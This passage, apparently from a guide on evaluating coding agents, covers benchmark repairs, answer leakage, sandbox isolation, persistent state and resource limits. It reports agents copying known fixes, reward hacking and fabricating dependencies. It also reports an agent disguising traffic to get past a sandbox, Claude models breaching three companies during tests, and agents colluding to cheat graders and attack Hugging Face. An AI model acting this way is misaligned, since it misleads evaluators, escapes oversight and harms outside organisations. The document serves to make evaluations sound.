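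The repairs raised scores by up to 12 points across 19 agents. The per-task results imply an average gain of about 4 points, and five tasks account for most of the change. On `polyglot-c-py`, the pass rate rose from 5% to 80% after a repair to the tests alone. The ranking barely changed, with a correlation of 0.958 between versions, where 1 means an identical order, and no agent moved more than three places. This fits the formula, since errors that affect all agents alike compress the gaps between scores without changing the order. The two weakest agents scored lower after the repairs. Buchanan and colleagues note that 19 of the 28 tasks were hard, so making them solvable helped these agents little. Some repairs also removed credit for wrong work, which most affects agents that produce a lot of it.

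Language models were useful auditors here, but the audit needed human reviewers as well. The reported accuracy figures imply that the workflow flagged about 35 tasks, including 20 of the 28 that were repaired. The team also tried the workflow on 34 tasks from a different collection, where people reviewed every task. It flagged 14, and the reviewers confirmed 12. The reviewers also found defects that the workflow had missed, including a wrong reference answer and an instruction with two plausible correct answers.

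### Repairing a task set step by step

In October 2026 Dan and colleagues published the most detailed account of a repair, for SWE-Bench Pro V2. In two earlier rounds they had corrected 40 container images and revised most of the 387 tasks flagged by an automated audit. They then did the following:

1. A language-model agent compared each instruction with the tests and the reference solution without running anything. It flagged 161 tasks, and a human auditor reviewed the flags.
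2. Four agents attempted every task. A language-model judge read the failed runs and decided whether the agent or the task was at fault. This flagged 54 tasks, 39 of them new, for a total of 200.
3. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours deciding whether each claimed defect was real, and cited the line that proved it. They rejected the flags on 45 tasks, and 26 of these had claimed that the instruction gave away the answer.
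4. The engineers edited faulty instructions under one criterion. If the reference solution adds a behaviour that a hidden test checks, the instruction must state the behaviour but not how the reference solution implements it.
5. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, wrote a solution from the edited instruction. The team accepted the edit only if this solution passed the hidden tests.
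6. A final review of the whole set made edits to 340 more tasks, including 116 instructions and the grading files of 223 tasks.
7. The team ran two gates on the finished set. The reference solution had to pass every task, and an empty patch had to fail every task.

Dan and colleagues counted each task once, under the defect that its main edit addressed:

| Defect | Usual effect | Tasks repaired | Tasks discarded |
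|---|---|---|---|
| Unstated requirement | Correct work fails | 119 | 22 |
| Instruction contradicts the tests | Correct work fails | 10 | 5 |
| Instruction gives away the answer | The task is too easy | 18 | 4 |
| Tests check too little | Incomplete work passes | 1 | 33 |
| Faulty grading code or environment | Correct work fails | 228 | 19 |
| Other | Varies | 15 | 6 |
| Total | | 391 | 89 |

Every task author should run both gates, since they take little effort. The empty patch would have exposed the problem with the τ-bench airline tasks, and rerunning the reference solution catches much of the drift. But SWE-bench's requirement of a fail-to-pass test is already much the same check, and the Pylint task met it. Apart from the empty patch, the gates test only the developers' solution.

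The blind re-implementation adds a correct solution by someone who has not seen the developers' code. An engineer working from the Pylint report would probably have chosen a different function name, and the import error would have exposed the missing requirement. None of the steps runs a plausible wrong solution, which is needed to find tests that check too little. Yu and colleagues' deliberately wrong patches serve this purpose. A task author can write two or three such patches by hand, for example by fixing only the case in the bug report.

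When an instruction and a test disagree, the task author must choose which to change. Dan and colleagues kept the tests fixed, with one small exception, because weakening a test to fit an instruction changes what the benchmark measures. If the tests were at fault, they discarded the task. Buchanan and colleagues more often changed the test to accept any correct solution. They argue that adding the test's requirements to the instruction gives the agent part of the solution, while relaxing the test keeps the task as hard as its author intended.

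Whether to add a missing detail to the instruction or change the test should depend on whether a user would care about the detail. In one SWE-Bench Pro task, from the security scanner Vuls, the test expects the name of a macOS application without its `.app` ending. A user would see that name in the scanner's output, so the instruction should specify it. After that repair, all five systems in the comparison solved the task, which no earlier configuration had solved. No user would care what Pylint's developers called an internal function, so the better repair there is to test the diagrams directly, although this takes more work than adding a sentence to the instruction.

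### Retire the benchmark or repair it

When OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro, it argued that flawed evaluations can distort safety and deployment decisions, and it called for experienced developers to write new benchmarks specifically for testing models. Dan and colleagues argue for repairing the existing benchmark instead. They point out that smaller and cheaper systems still score between 87.2% and 97.5% on V2, the repaired version. They also say that comparisons of cost or speed make sense only when every task is solvable and correctly graded. A company can also use V2 to check a new version of its product, since a failure on a task that all recent systems solve deserves investigation. Dan and colleagues maintain SWE-Bench Pro, so they have an interest in its continued use, and they carried out and assessed the repair themselves.

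Their results support OpenAI's criticism of the original set. They changed or removed 480 of the 731 tasks, although many changes affected only grading files. They have good evidence that the remaining tasks are solvable, because each was solved by at least one system they tested. They have less evidence that wrong solutions fail, because they discarded the tasks where they found weak tests but did not systematically try wrong solutions on the others.

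V2 is of little use for OpenAI's purpose, tracking the most capable models, even if every grade is correct, because the best system fails only 4 of the 642 tasks. A 51-task subset called Hard spreads the systems from 52.9% to 98.0% but does not separate the top four. Hard consists of tasks that at least two of five model families failed, and choosing tasks by failure tends to collect any remaining defective ones, as in OpenAI's own sample of 138. The team removed three of the 54 candidates for Hard after expert review. OpenAI's preferred remedy, a new benchmark, will also need maintenance. People wrote Terminal-Bench 2.0 specifically to test agents, and 31% of its tasks still needed repair within six months.

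### Scores from different versions

Terminal-Bench has had five versions since May 2025, which Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* lists:

| Version | Released | Tasks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | May 2025 | 80 | First release |
| 2.0 | November 2025 | 89 | New, harder set |
| 2.1 | May 2026 | 89 | 28 tasks repaired |
| 3.0 | July 2026 | 74 | New set |
| 4.0 | August 2026 | 66 | 8 tasks removed, 20 revised |

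GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's Codex scaffold scores 87.4% on version 2.1, according to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, and 58.2% on version 4.0. The tasks differ between versions, so the lower score does not mean the model got worse. Mistaking a change in the benchmark for a change in ability is harder to notice when scores rise. The best published result on SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks is about 19 points higher on V2 than on the original set, but the newer result used a different agent, repaired instructions, fewer tasks, and stricter rules on network access and grading.

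Adding a fixed number of points does not convert one version's scores to another's, even when the list of tasks stays the same. Between Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 2.1, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 gained 12.1 points, the largest increase that Terminal-Bench (2026) reports, while the two weakest agents in Buchanan and colleagues' comparison scored lower. A repair changes *f* and *g* by different amounts on different tasks, and agents differ in which tasks they can solve. To compare an old agent with a new one, a tester should run both on the same version. If the old agent is no longer available, the tester can make a rough comparison using the 61 tasks that did not change between 2.0 and 2.1, provided that the old agent's result on each of those tasks is available and the other test conditions match.

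Buchanan and colleagues recommend that each release have a version number, a digital fingerprint for every task, and a public record of the changes. A short summary of the changes is not enough. Their paper says the defect in the task `query-optimize` was an unstated rule that the database file must stay identical byte for byte, while Terminal-Bench's release note for the same version says the tests expected output for one database system when the instruction named another. A later reader needs the old and new task files to see exactly what changed.

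## Controlling what the agent can reach

An agent that can read the answer while it works can pass without solving the task, even if the instruction is clear and the grader is fair. For a task made from a merged fix, the answer always exists somewhere, because the project's developers have already written it. The tester has to decide which files, programs and network addresses the agent may reach, then check that the sandbox enforces that decision.

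### Where the answer can be

The repository itself may contain the fix. Git, the version-control program that most projects use, stores every saved version of the code, so an image made from a complete copy of a repository can include versions later than the agent's starting point. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched its logs of SWE-bench Verified runs for this leak after other users had reported it. In some runs Claude Opus 4 had viewed later commits, including one that changed the tests for the bug it was fixing, but CAISI found no run where it had viewed the fix itself. Abadji, Abdin and colleagues' *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), from the model developer Poolside, found that four official benchmarks (SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Multilingual, SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench 2.0) leaked answers through the history in their images or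 through web search.

The public web usually has the fix too, on the page of the merged pull request and in the project's current code. In CAISI's logs, OpenAI's model o3 downloaded the latest version of a library from the code-hosting site GitHub and read someone else's fix for the function. Models can also find answers on websites that host benchmarks. According to NIST, the standards institute that CAISI belongs to, the company Scale AI found that models' scores fell by about 15% when it blocked one such site, Hugging Face.

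Installed software can also contain the answer. The library an agent has to repair is often available as a public package, and o3 sometimes installed the newest release and read its source code. A package cache inside the image also exposes the answer if it holds a release from after the fix.

Benchmark builders sometimes leave solutions or hidden tests where the agent can read them. In a SWE-Bench Pro task from Ansible, a program for configuring computers, the container held the developers' finished code and the hidden tests. Shao and colleagues report that the agent read both and checked that its own files were identical to the developers'. In Cybench, a set of security puzzles, CAISI found a solution in a configuration file that the agent could open.

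### Leakage and contamination

A sandbox cannot stop a model from recalling a fix that was in its training data. CAISI distinguishes this training contamination from answer leakage, which happens during the run. A model released last month cannot have trained on a fix written last week, but an agent using it may still find that fix online. Cutting off the network stops the agent from looking up a fix, but the model may still remember it from training.

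OpenAI tested for contamination directly in its February 2026 analysis of SWE-bench Verified. For each task, GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview over 15 turns. GPT-5 had the task's identifier, description, tests and reference solution, and it could change its approach after each reply. One judge model rated how much task-specific information the replies contained. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much in its questions.

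All three models reproduced the reference solution, or exact details of the task description, for some tasks. Given only the identifier of a Django task, Gemini 3 Flash produced the description and the changed code, including the line numbers. OpenAI had first become suspicious because GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible.

OpenAI published examples but no count of affected tasks, so the analysis establishes that Verified is contaminated but not how many points the contamination adds to scores. Some examples are also weaker evidence than others. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted several lines from the astronomy library Astropy word for word, but the fix deleted those lines, so the model could have learned them from any earlier copy of the file. On SWE-Bench Pro, the same procedure found fewer and milder cases, and no model produced a complete reference solution word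 for word.

To address contamination, testers have to change the tasks, for example by using ones written privately or taken from bugs fixed after the model's training ended. Leakage requires a change to the environment instead, and testers can measure its effect by running the same tasks with and without the leak.

### What scores lose without the leaks

Cursor, which sells a coding agent and trains its own model, Composer, made this comparison in June 2026. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes an audit followed by a rerun. In the audit, a language model read the transcripts of 731 runs on SWE-Bench Pro by Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting. It saw the task and the transcript but not the grade, and judged whether the agent had retrieved the known fix or worked one out. In 57% of the runs, the agent found the merged pull request or the corrected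 file on the web and reproduced the fix almost word for word. In 9%, it took the fix from the repository's history. Among the runs that passed, 63% had retrieved the fix.

Cursor then repeated the benchmark in a sealed environment. It replaced each repository's history with a single commit and blocked all network traffic except requests to approved package registries. It did the same for SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of similar tasks in several programming languages.

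| Benchmark | Model | Open (%) | Sealed (%) | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 87.1 | 73.0 | 14.1 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Composer 2.5 | 74.7 | 54.0 | 20.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.16 | 82.03 | 9.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Composer 2.5 | 79.15 | 71.60 | 7.5 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.80 | 74.40 | 3.4 |
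| SWE-bench Multilingual | Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.33 | 76.06 | 0.3 |

The leaks distort comparisons between models because the losses are so uneven. Opus 4.8 leads the older Opus 4.6 by 14.8 points on the open version of Multilingual and by 6.0 points on the sealed one, so about 60% of the apparent progress disappears. Composer 2.5 drops from ninth place to last among the 18 combinations of model and effort setting that Cursor tested.

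Cursor has an interest in this result because it promotes its own benchmark of private code, CursorBench. But its own model, Composer, had the largest loss in the study, and Jain gives this as a reason not to rely on the model's ordinary SWE-Bench Pro score. A more serious reservation is that sealing cut the agents off from online documentation and the project's earlier history as well as the fixes. Some outcomes also change between runs, so the smaller losses in particular may have little to do with copying.

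### A copied solution does not prove inability

Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix in 63% of its SWE-Bench Pro passes, but its score fell by only 16% (14.1 of 87.1 points) in the sealed rerun. It passed about 637 tasks with the leaks open, and had copied the fix in about 401 of them. It passed about 534 in the sealed environment, a loss of 103. If every lost pass was a copied one and no failure became a pass, the agent still solved 298 of the 401 tasks, or about three quarters, when it could not copy the fix.

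Counting every copied solution as a failure would have given this agent 32%, less than half its sealed score, while ignoring the copying would have given it 87%. Looking up a fix is often the quickest way to finish a task, and agents evidently do it on many tasks they could solve without help.

Dan and colleagues measured this more directly when they repaired SWE-Bench Pro, because they tracked the copied tasks themselves. Before they closed the network, a leading model had copied the reference solution word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model still solved 237 of those tasks (68%). Both studies therefore suggest that a quarter to a third of the passes on copied tasks depended on the leak, and that the agent could have passed the rest without it.

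Dan and colleagues also cite SWE-Bench Pro Verified (Zheng, Shang and colleagues, 2026), a separate repair that blocks code-hosting sites and hides test files. With the leaks blocked, 186 of one model's passes became failures and 15 failures became passes. Chance alone would produce about as many changes in each direction, so it can explain only a small part of the 186. If the comparison covered each of the 731 public tasks once, the net loss of 171 passes is 23 percentage points, more than either model lost in Cursor's study.

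A result that holds up in the sealed rerun does not prove that the agent worked out the fix. The repositories and their fixes are older than the models, so some of the 237 may come from memory. Dan and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation for V2.

How often agents copy depends heavily on the model and the setup. Hamin and Edelman reported in late 2025 that agents succeeded by looking up newer code in only 0.1% of CAISI's SWE-bench Verified logs, a figure they describe as a lower bound. Those logs came from older models. Jain concludes from the much higher rates at Cursor that the behaviour is far more common in newer, more sophisticated models, although the GPT models did not show the same increase. Claude Opus 5, which is newer than Opus 4.8, did not show it either. It contacted code-hosting sites in 32 of 642 runs and downloaded the task's own repository in 25 when Dan and colleagues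 left the network open on V2. The prompt may explain part of the difference, because Cursor saw more attempts when it told the model to keep working without stopping. A low rate in one setup is therefore weak evidence that another setup needs no controls.

### The controls and what each costs

A tester can clean the repository's history in two ways. Cursor deletes all of it, starts the agent from a new single-commit repository, and restores the original only for grading. This is simple to verify, but the agent loses the record of past changes, which developers use to learn why code was written a certain way. The other way is to remove only the later commits, which keeps that record but is easier to get wrong. SWE-bench's maintainers have stripped later commits from their images, and Jain notes that the images needed further cleanup in early 2026.

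In V2's protocol, the sandbox can reach only the model's address while the agent works. This restriction doesn't block the web search that some scaffolds offer through the provider's servers, so Dan and colleagues switched those tools off separately. They open the network again for grading because 32 tasks download dependencies while their tests run.

Blocking network access hinders agents that need it for ordinary work. Installing packages was the most common use of the internet in CAISI's logs, ahead of uses such as reading documentation. In a closed sandbox, the image has to include every dependency, and the instruction may have to state which version is installed or that there is no network. Some agents on V2 fabricated a dependency when they could not download it. In one run, Gemini disguised a package request as traffic to the model's address, and the sandbox blocked the request.

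An allow-list for package registries lets the agent install what it needs while blocking every other address. But the registry may also offer later releases of the library under repair, and o3 found some of its answers in such releases. To close that gap, the registry would have to serve only versions from before the fix. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that its coding evaluations now run fully offline, while its security evaluations allow package installation and a few approved websites.

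A block-list, like the one in SWE-Bench Pro Verified, interferes less with legitimate use, but it blocks only the addresses that someone thought to include. One agent in Cursor's study found a page that mirrored a SWE-bench task along with its hidden tests and reference solution.

V2's harness grades the patch in a fresh container, so replaced programs, altered package caches and leftover files that could accidentally disturb grading do not carry over. Dan and colleagues showed why this is needed with a scripted agent that changed no source code and only replaced a program the grader used. The original harness graded in the agent's own sandbox and gave this agent full marks. The fabricated dependencies they report also passed in the agent's sandbox but failed in the clean container.

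This control needs a second container for every run. When the two grades disagree, V2's harness grades twice more in clean containers and takes the majority of the three clean grades. The control misses a fake library that is part of the patch, so Dan and colleagues also inspect the patches for signs of one. It does not suit tasks like Terminal-Bench's, where the container itself is part of the answer.

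### Answers that the test equipment gives away

Network controls do not help when the benchmark's builders put the answer in the sandbox. Shao and colleagues audited all 36 tasks of AutoLab, a benchmark of long research and engineering tasks, and found that 24 offered a way to score without doing the intended work. In 8 of these, the agent could read information it was not supposed to have. In 11, the fault was in the evaluation pipeline, the code that runs and scores the submission. Four had answers that were already public, and in the last one, the regular structure of the data revealed the solution.

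One task is to build the smallest neural network that can judge positions in the game Connect-3. Its builders placed the correct answers for the test positions in the image where the agent works. Another task measures a sorting program's speed over five runs on the same numbers, so a program that saved its first result would look very fast. The fixes are to create the test answers in a separate grading environment and to generate new, secret input for each timed run.

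All 24 tasks had a weakness, but in several of them the agent did not use it. On the sorting task, the agent wrote a genuine sorting program. On a database task, it ignored expected results that were readable in the image and wrote the required code. The paper's summary reports "evidence of exposures and reward hacking" in 66.7% of AutoLab tasks, which readers could mistake for the share of tasks where agents cheated. The audit is strong evidence of how often builders make such mistakes on this benchmark, but weak evidence of how far its published scores are inflated. One of the pipeline faults could even lower scores, because contradictory settings could force a zero whatever the agent submitted.

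Configuration mistakes are another reason to test a sandbox before trusting it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed in July that Claude models had reached the internet during evaluations and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. According to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026), a misconfiguration had left the test environments online, although the models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access.

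A tester can check isolation with a short script that runs inside the sandbox with the agent's permissions. The script should try to contact a code-hosting site, a package registry and an arbitrary outside address, look for commits later than the starting one, and try to read the grader's directory. If it succeeds at anything the stated policy forbids, the tester should fix the fault before the first run. The check also has to cover tools that run outside the sandbox. Shao and colleagues recommend a new audit whenever the tasks, agent, harness or scoring changes.

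### What a sealed test leaves out

Developers read documentation, search old commits and look up how other people solved similar problems. An agent in a fully sealed sandbox can do none of this, so its score measures only how well it can repair software from the code, the instruction and what the model remembers. Sealing the sandbox may also favour a model that has memorised a library's documentation over one that is good at finding and using it.

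But an open test on old public bugs is also unrealistic. A developer with a new bug can search the web for related problems but usually cannot find the finished fix, because nobody has written it yet. The most realistic environment would remove only what appeared after the bug report. Testers can nearly do this for a repository's history and for packages, but not for the live web, where old documentation and new fixes are mixed together.

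As another option, CAISI suggests telling agents in the prompt which uses of the internet are allowed and which are forbidden. For one security benchmark, it now lets agents download the target's source code but not look up analyses of the vulnerability. This keeps more of the real work in the task than a closed network does. But the score then depends on evaluators catching violations, because an agent that breaks the rule undetected would have an advantage over one that follows it.

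A tester who wants to know whether an agent can repair unfamiliar bugs should block its access to the fixes. A company that wants to know how a product performs with its usual tools should leave those tools on and use tasks without a public answer. With public tasks, it is most informative to report two scores, one with access to the fixes and one without, since the gap shows how much the first score depends on that access. Many organisations can afford the second run. Dan and colleagues report an average of $2.90 per task in model fees for their Claude Code runs, or about $1,900 for all 642 tasks. The report should also state which setting the tester chose. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without, and discovered the difference only by reading transcripts.

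Private repositories avoid much of the conflict, because an agent can use the web freely if the fix has never been online. Jain gives this as one reason Cursor prefers non-public code. But the answer still exists inside the company. Rajendhran, in *Preventing agents from cheating on our custom SWE-Bench*, describes a benchmark that the software company Superconductor made from its own merged pull requests. Agents recovered solutions from the repository's history, from the pull requests and through GitHub's command-line tool, so the company had to add safeguards. A private benchmark needs a cleaned history and an agent account that cannot open the company's finished work.

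Outsiders also cannot check private tasks for the defects they have found in public ones. When users discovered the history leak in SWE-bench, they could use published transcripts to assess its effect on the leaderboard. CAISI cites this as a reason to share transcripts. The owner of a private benchmark can publish a sample of tasks and transcripts, but those tasks are then no longer private, and outsiders still cannot check the rest. One company's code is also a narrow sample of software, so the score is weaker evidence for anyone else.

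## Handling state that persists within and between runs

A coding agent can do correct work in a well-sealed sandbox and still fail because of something left over from an earlier action or run. Persistent state is anything an action changes that remains visible to later actions, the grader or later runs, such as files, caches, running processes, installed packages and saved notes. Some of it has to persist, since a repair is a change to files. The tester has to decide what should carry over and make sure nothing else does.

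### From the agent to the grader

During a run, the agent is responsible for most of the state it leaves behind. If it starts a web server, edits the code and doesn't restart the server, its next request goes to the old program. Noticing this is part of the skill being tested, so the evaluation harness should not clean up this state while the agent works. But the measurement goes wrong when the grader runs something other than the code the agent submitted.

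This happened in SWE-Bench Pro because of how Python caches compiled code. When Python loads a source file, it stores a compiled copy along with the source's size and modification time. If both still match at the next import, Python loads the compiled copy instead of the source. Dan and colleagues found a case where an agent had set its changes aside with `git stash` and then restored them. The old compiled files still matched the restored source in size and modification time, so the grader imported the original code and would have failed even a perfect repair.

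In 44 runs, the old grader could not apply the hidden tests because the agent had edited test data. Grading in a fresh container gets rid of stale compiled files, which a patch normally leaves out, but it does not remove these edits, because they are part of the patch. V2's grader therefore restores every file that the hidden tests will change, along with other test data that the agent modified. It needs exceptions for six tasks whose reference solutions change test data, because restoring that data would erase part of a correct answer. It also deletes lock files left by killed git commands, since these files can block later git commands.

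A scaffold can also cause the agent to leave behind files that break the grader. Pi and OpenCode, two of the scaffolds that Dan and colleagues tested, make the agent use a different version of Node from the grader's. (Node runs JavaScript outside a browser.) In 13 of about 3,850 runs with these scaffolds, the agent rebuilt a compiled module with its version of Node, and the grader crashed on that module. Each of these runs counted as a failure by the agent.

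A stricter approach is to rebuild the program from source. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) describes a harness that copies the agent's workspace into a separate container and can leave out all build outputs. The grader recompiles the source and stops the agent's processes before it computes the score. This approach often can't be used for Terminal-Bench tasks, because the solution may be a running server. In that case, the task author can list the files and processes that a solution should leave behind, and a reviewer can check any other change.

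### From one run to another

Anthropic warns in its guide that leftover files, cached data and exhausted resources can make several runs fail together. Leftovers can also raise scores, as in some of the company's internal evaluations, where Claude gained an advantage by reading the git history of previous runs. Information also commonly carries over through a storage volume shared by all containers, a package cache, or the notes that some scaffolds save for later sessions. These notes are often stored outside the repository, so a fresh copy of the code does not remove them. If the claim is that an agent learns from past sessions, the notes should persist, and the tester should report the order of the runs.

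Runs can also influence each other while they are in progress. In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a security benchmark, intending to isolate each one. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 of the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. METR traced the contact to a service that the agents used to install packages. The agents had separate sandboxes but shared this service, which did not hide one user's activity from another. Many messages were about ways to cheat the grader. Some agents with the same task formed teams, and about 700 agents took part in an attack on the company Hugging Face.

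Contact of this kind breaks the assumption that each run is separate evidence. Suppose an agent passes 14 of 20 runs of one task, but found the solution in only one run and copied it in the other 13. The 70% success rate then reflects a single discovery, and the usual confidence interval would be far too narrow. Failures also become unreliable evidence. According to METR, some agents risked failing their own task by running experiments to gather information for the others. Excluding every run with recorded messages would not fully solve this, because the investigators' data missed some of the communication.

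This incident shows that separate containers do not fully isolate agents when the containers share a service the agents can write to. But one incident is not enough to tell how often agents communicate in ordinary coding evaluations, especially since this benchmark included tasks no agent could solve, and most of the agents involved had started looking for a way to cheat after receiving one. The safest fix is to give each run its own copy of the service. A shared read-only copy uses fewer resources, but it must also hide each agent's requests from the others.

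### Changes over months

An unchanged image can stop working because something outside it changed. Some of the SWE-Bench Pro images use Debian 11, a Linux version whose package sources had reached end of life, and OpenCode's installer failed on them until Dan and colleagues patched the images. The 32 tasks in V2 that download dependencies during grading carry a similar risk, since a correct solution will fail if a registry withdraws one of those packages.

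Testers can store the dependencies in the image or on a server they control, and rerun the reference solution before each new set of runs. Both steps matter most when testers compare a new agent's results with results from months earlier, because a broken download could otherwise look like a difference between the agents.

### Snapshot, reset and proof

A reset procedure has five steps:

1. Start every run from a fixed image, identified by a fingerprint of its contents. A label such as "latest" may refer to a different image next week.
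2. Take a snapshot of the machine's state before the agent starts.
3. Take another when the agent stops, before grading begins, and compare the two.
4. Delete the container and its storage volumes, then create new ones from the image. Cleaning up a used container removes only the leftovers that someone thought of.
5. Prove that the reset works.

The comparison should cover the whole machine, because `git status` lists changes only inside the repository and skips ignored files, which usually include compiled Python files.

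| What to compare | Leftovers it can reveal |
|---|---|
| All files, including ignored ones and those outside the repository | Stale compiled files, edited caches, lock files, saved notes |
| Installed packages and the location of each program | A replaced program, or a version that differs from the grader's |
| Running processes, open network ports and scheduled jobs | A server still running, or a program that could change files during grading |
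| Storage volumes and shared services | Files or messages that another run could read |

To check that the reset works, the tester runs an agent that does nothing, resets the environment and runs the agent again. Snapshots taken at the start of each run should match, apart from expected differences such as clock times and process numbers. A mismatch means the image changes between runs or the harness leaves something behind.

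Two idle runs can match even if the reset removes nothing, because an idle agent leaves nothing to remove. The tester should therefore run a short script between them that leaves a harmless marker everywhere an agent can write: in a file outside the repository, a background process, the scaffold's notes and each shared service. If any marker appears in the second idle run, the reset has failed. Searching for the markers from another sandbox at the same time also tests for a shared channel like the one METR found.

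Some evaluations need to save a used environment and start new runs from it. In *SWE-Residual*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this with the work agents left after failed attempts. For repository tasks, they saved every change as a patch and applied it to a clean copy. For Terminal-Bench tasks, they replayed the recorded commands in a new container and saved the result with a tool that also preserves running processes. Each new run began from its own copy. They discarded 5 of 170 repository states and 4 of 37 machine states because the reconstruction failed, the environment was unusable, or the grader did not return a valid failure. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a whole machine is harder to reproduce than a patch.

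### Tasks that build on the agent's own work

In some evaluations, state is supposed to carry over between steps. Multi-step SWE has 69 tasks with 574 steps, and each task takes one codebase through 5 to 15 of them. In one task, the agent must write an interpreter for version 5.1 of the programming language Lua, then upgrade it through version 5.5. Each step has its own instruction, grader and time limit of two to four hours. It starts from the workspace the agent left after the previous step, and in most tasks the agent is also asked to keep a handoff note in that workspace. The harness runs every step even if an earlier one failed, and the agent may repair its earlier work. A run solves the task only if it passes every step.

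An agent's pass rate per step does not determine how often it finishes the whole task. Suppose a task has ten steps and an agent passes each one 90% of the time. If the steps are independent, its chance of passing all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. Now suppose that failures cluster, and the agent passes 97% of steps that follow a pass and 27% of those that follow a failure. It still passes 90% of steps overall, but its chance of passing all ten is 0.90 × 0.97⁹, or 68%.

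Zeng and colleagues ran nine models four times on each task. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 56.8% of steps but solved 18.5% of tasks. If the outcomes of its steps were independent, it would solve a task of the median length, eight steps, about 1% of the time. Across all models, agents passed 70.2% of steps when they had passed the previous step and 14.1% when they had failed it.

That gap has causes besides inherited errors. If an agent passed every step of the easy tasks and none of the hard ones, it would pass 100% of the steps that follow a pass and 0% of those that follow a failure, even if no step affected another. Most of the graders also retest earlier behaviour, so one unrepaired defect can make the agent fail several steps.

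### The agent's own state or the reference state

Starting each step from the agent's own workspace tests whether it can carry a project through a series of requests, while starting from the reference solution to the earlier steps tests how well it can do one step on sound code. *SlopCodeBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents repeatedly extend their own programs, uses the first design. The paper explains that replacing the agent's code with a reference solution would break the link between early decisions and later problems.

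The first design alone cannot show why late steps fail. One task in Multi-step SWE asks the agent to implement 14 successive versions of the rules of Ethereum, a blockchain. Of 36 runs, 15 passed the first step, but only 6, 3 and 6 passed the last three. Those last versions add demanding features, including new cryptographic operations, so the steps may simply be harder, or the agents' earlier mistakes may have caused the later failures. Running the same steps from the reference state would help to separate the two explanations, and Zeng and colleagues name this as future work. A failed step does not always make the next one fail, since at least three of the 6 runs that passed the 14th step had failed the 13th.

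Li and colleagues provide related evidence, because they kept the request and hidden tests the same and changed only the starting state. In one condition the agent began with a clean repository. In the other it began with the work of a different agent that had reported success but failed the hidden tests, and it received no warning of this. These are the results on 90 tasks from DeepSWE, a benchmark of feature requests for open-source projects:

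| Model | Clean start (%) | Start from failed work (%) | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 72.2 | 20.0 | 52.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 68.9 | 15.4 | 53.5 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 65.6 | 33.5 | 32.0 |
| Kimi-K2.8-Preview | 57.8 | 13.0 | 44.8 |
| Qwen-3.8-Flash | 51.1 | 30.6 | 20.6 |

The agents usually accepted the existing work. In 59% to 88% of the failed runs, depending on the model, exactly the same tests failed at the end as at the start. From a clean start, the same models passed 73% to 88% of those tests. On one task, Gemini inspected the inherited code, ran the package's visible tests, saw them pass and submitted without changing a file.

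These losses are probably larger than ordinary leftovers would cause, because Li and colleagues kept only states that looked finished and were known to fail. The agents also inherited someone else's attempt at the same request, whereas agents in Multi-step SWE receive a new request for code they wrote themselves. Still, the results show that a sandbox left by a failed run can greatly lower the next agent's score. The losses also varied so much between models that Qwen moved from last place to second.

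A tester with the budget for extra runs should start each step from both the agent's own earlier code and the reference code, and report the results separately. Multi-step SWE already has a reference solution for every step, so this would require no new tasks. The difference between the results would estimate how much the agent's earlier work lowers its performance, although the agent may also find the reference code harder to work with because it did not write that code.

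## Setting resources, time limits and the scaffold

An agent in a clean, well-sealed sandbox can still fail because the machine has too little memory or time runs out. The score also depends on token limits and the scaffold. Some of these settings change scores by less than rerunning the same test does, and others by more than 30 points.

### Memory and processor limits

Anthropic noticed the problem when its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match the public leaderboard. Up to 6% of tasks were failing because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. The company traced the mismatch to how its cluster enforced the memory and processor allocation that the benchmark recommends for each task.

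The software that runs containers reserves a guaranteed allocation of memory for each container and terminates any container that reaches its kill limit. Anthropic's cluster set both to the recommended figure. Suppose that figure is 2 GB and a compiler briefly needs 2.3 GB (invented numbers). With a kill limit of 2 GB, the run ends and counts as a failure, even if the agent was close to a correct solution. With a kill limit of 6 GB, the compiler finishes. The service that hosts the leaderboard's sandboxes lets containers exceed their allocation for a while, so its runs had fewer of these failures.

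To measure the effect, Anthropic ran the benchmark under six resource settings with the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks. It reports these results for three of them:

| Resource limit | Infrastructure errors | Score compared with the strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| The specified amount (strict) | 5.8% | – |
| Three times the specified amount | 2.1% | No detectable difference (p = 0.40) |
| None | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

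Raising the memory limit to as much as three times the specified amount prevented crashes but hardly changed the score, because most of the runs that crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the limit entirely reduced infrastructure errors by only another 1.6 points but raised the score by almost 4 points. Fewer crashes can therefore explain less than half of that rise. The rest came from agents using approaches that need a lot of memory, such as installing large dependencies or running heavy test suites.

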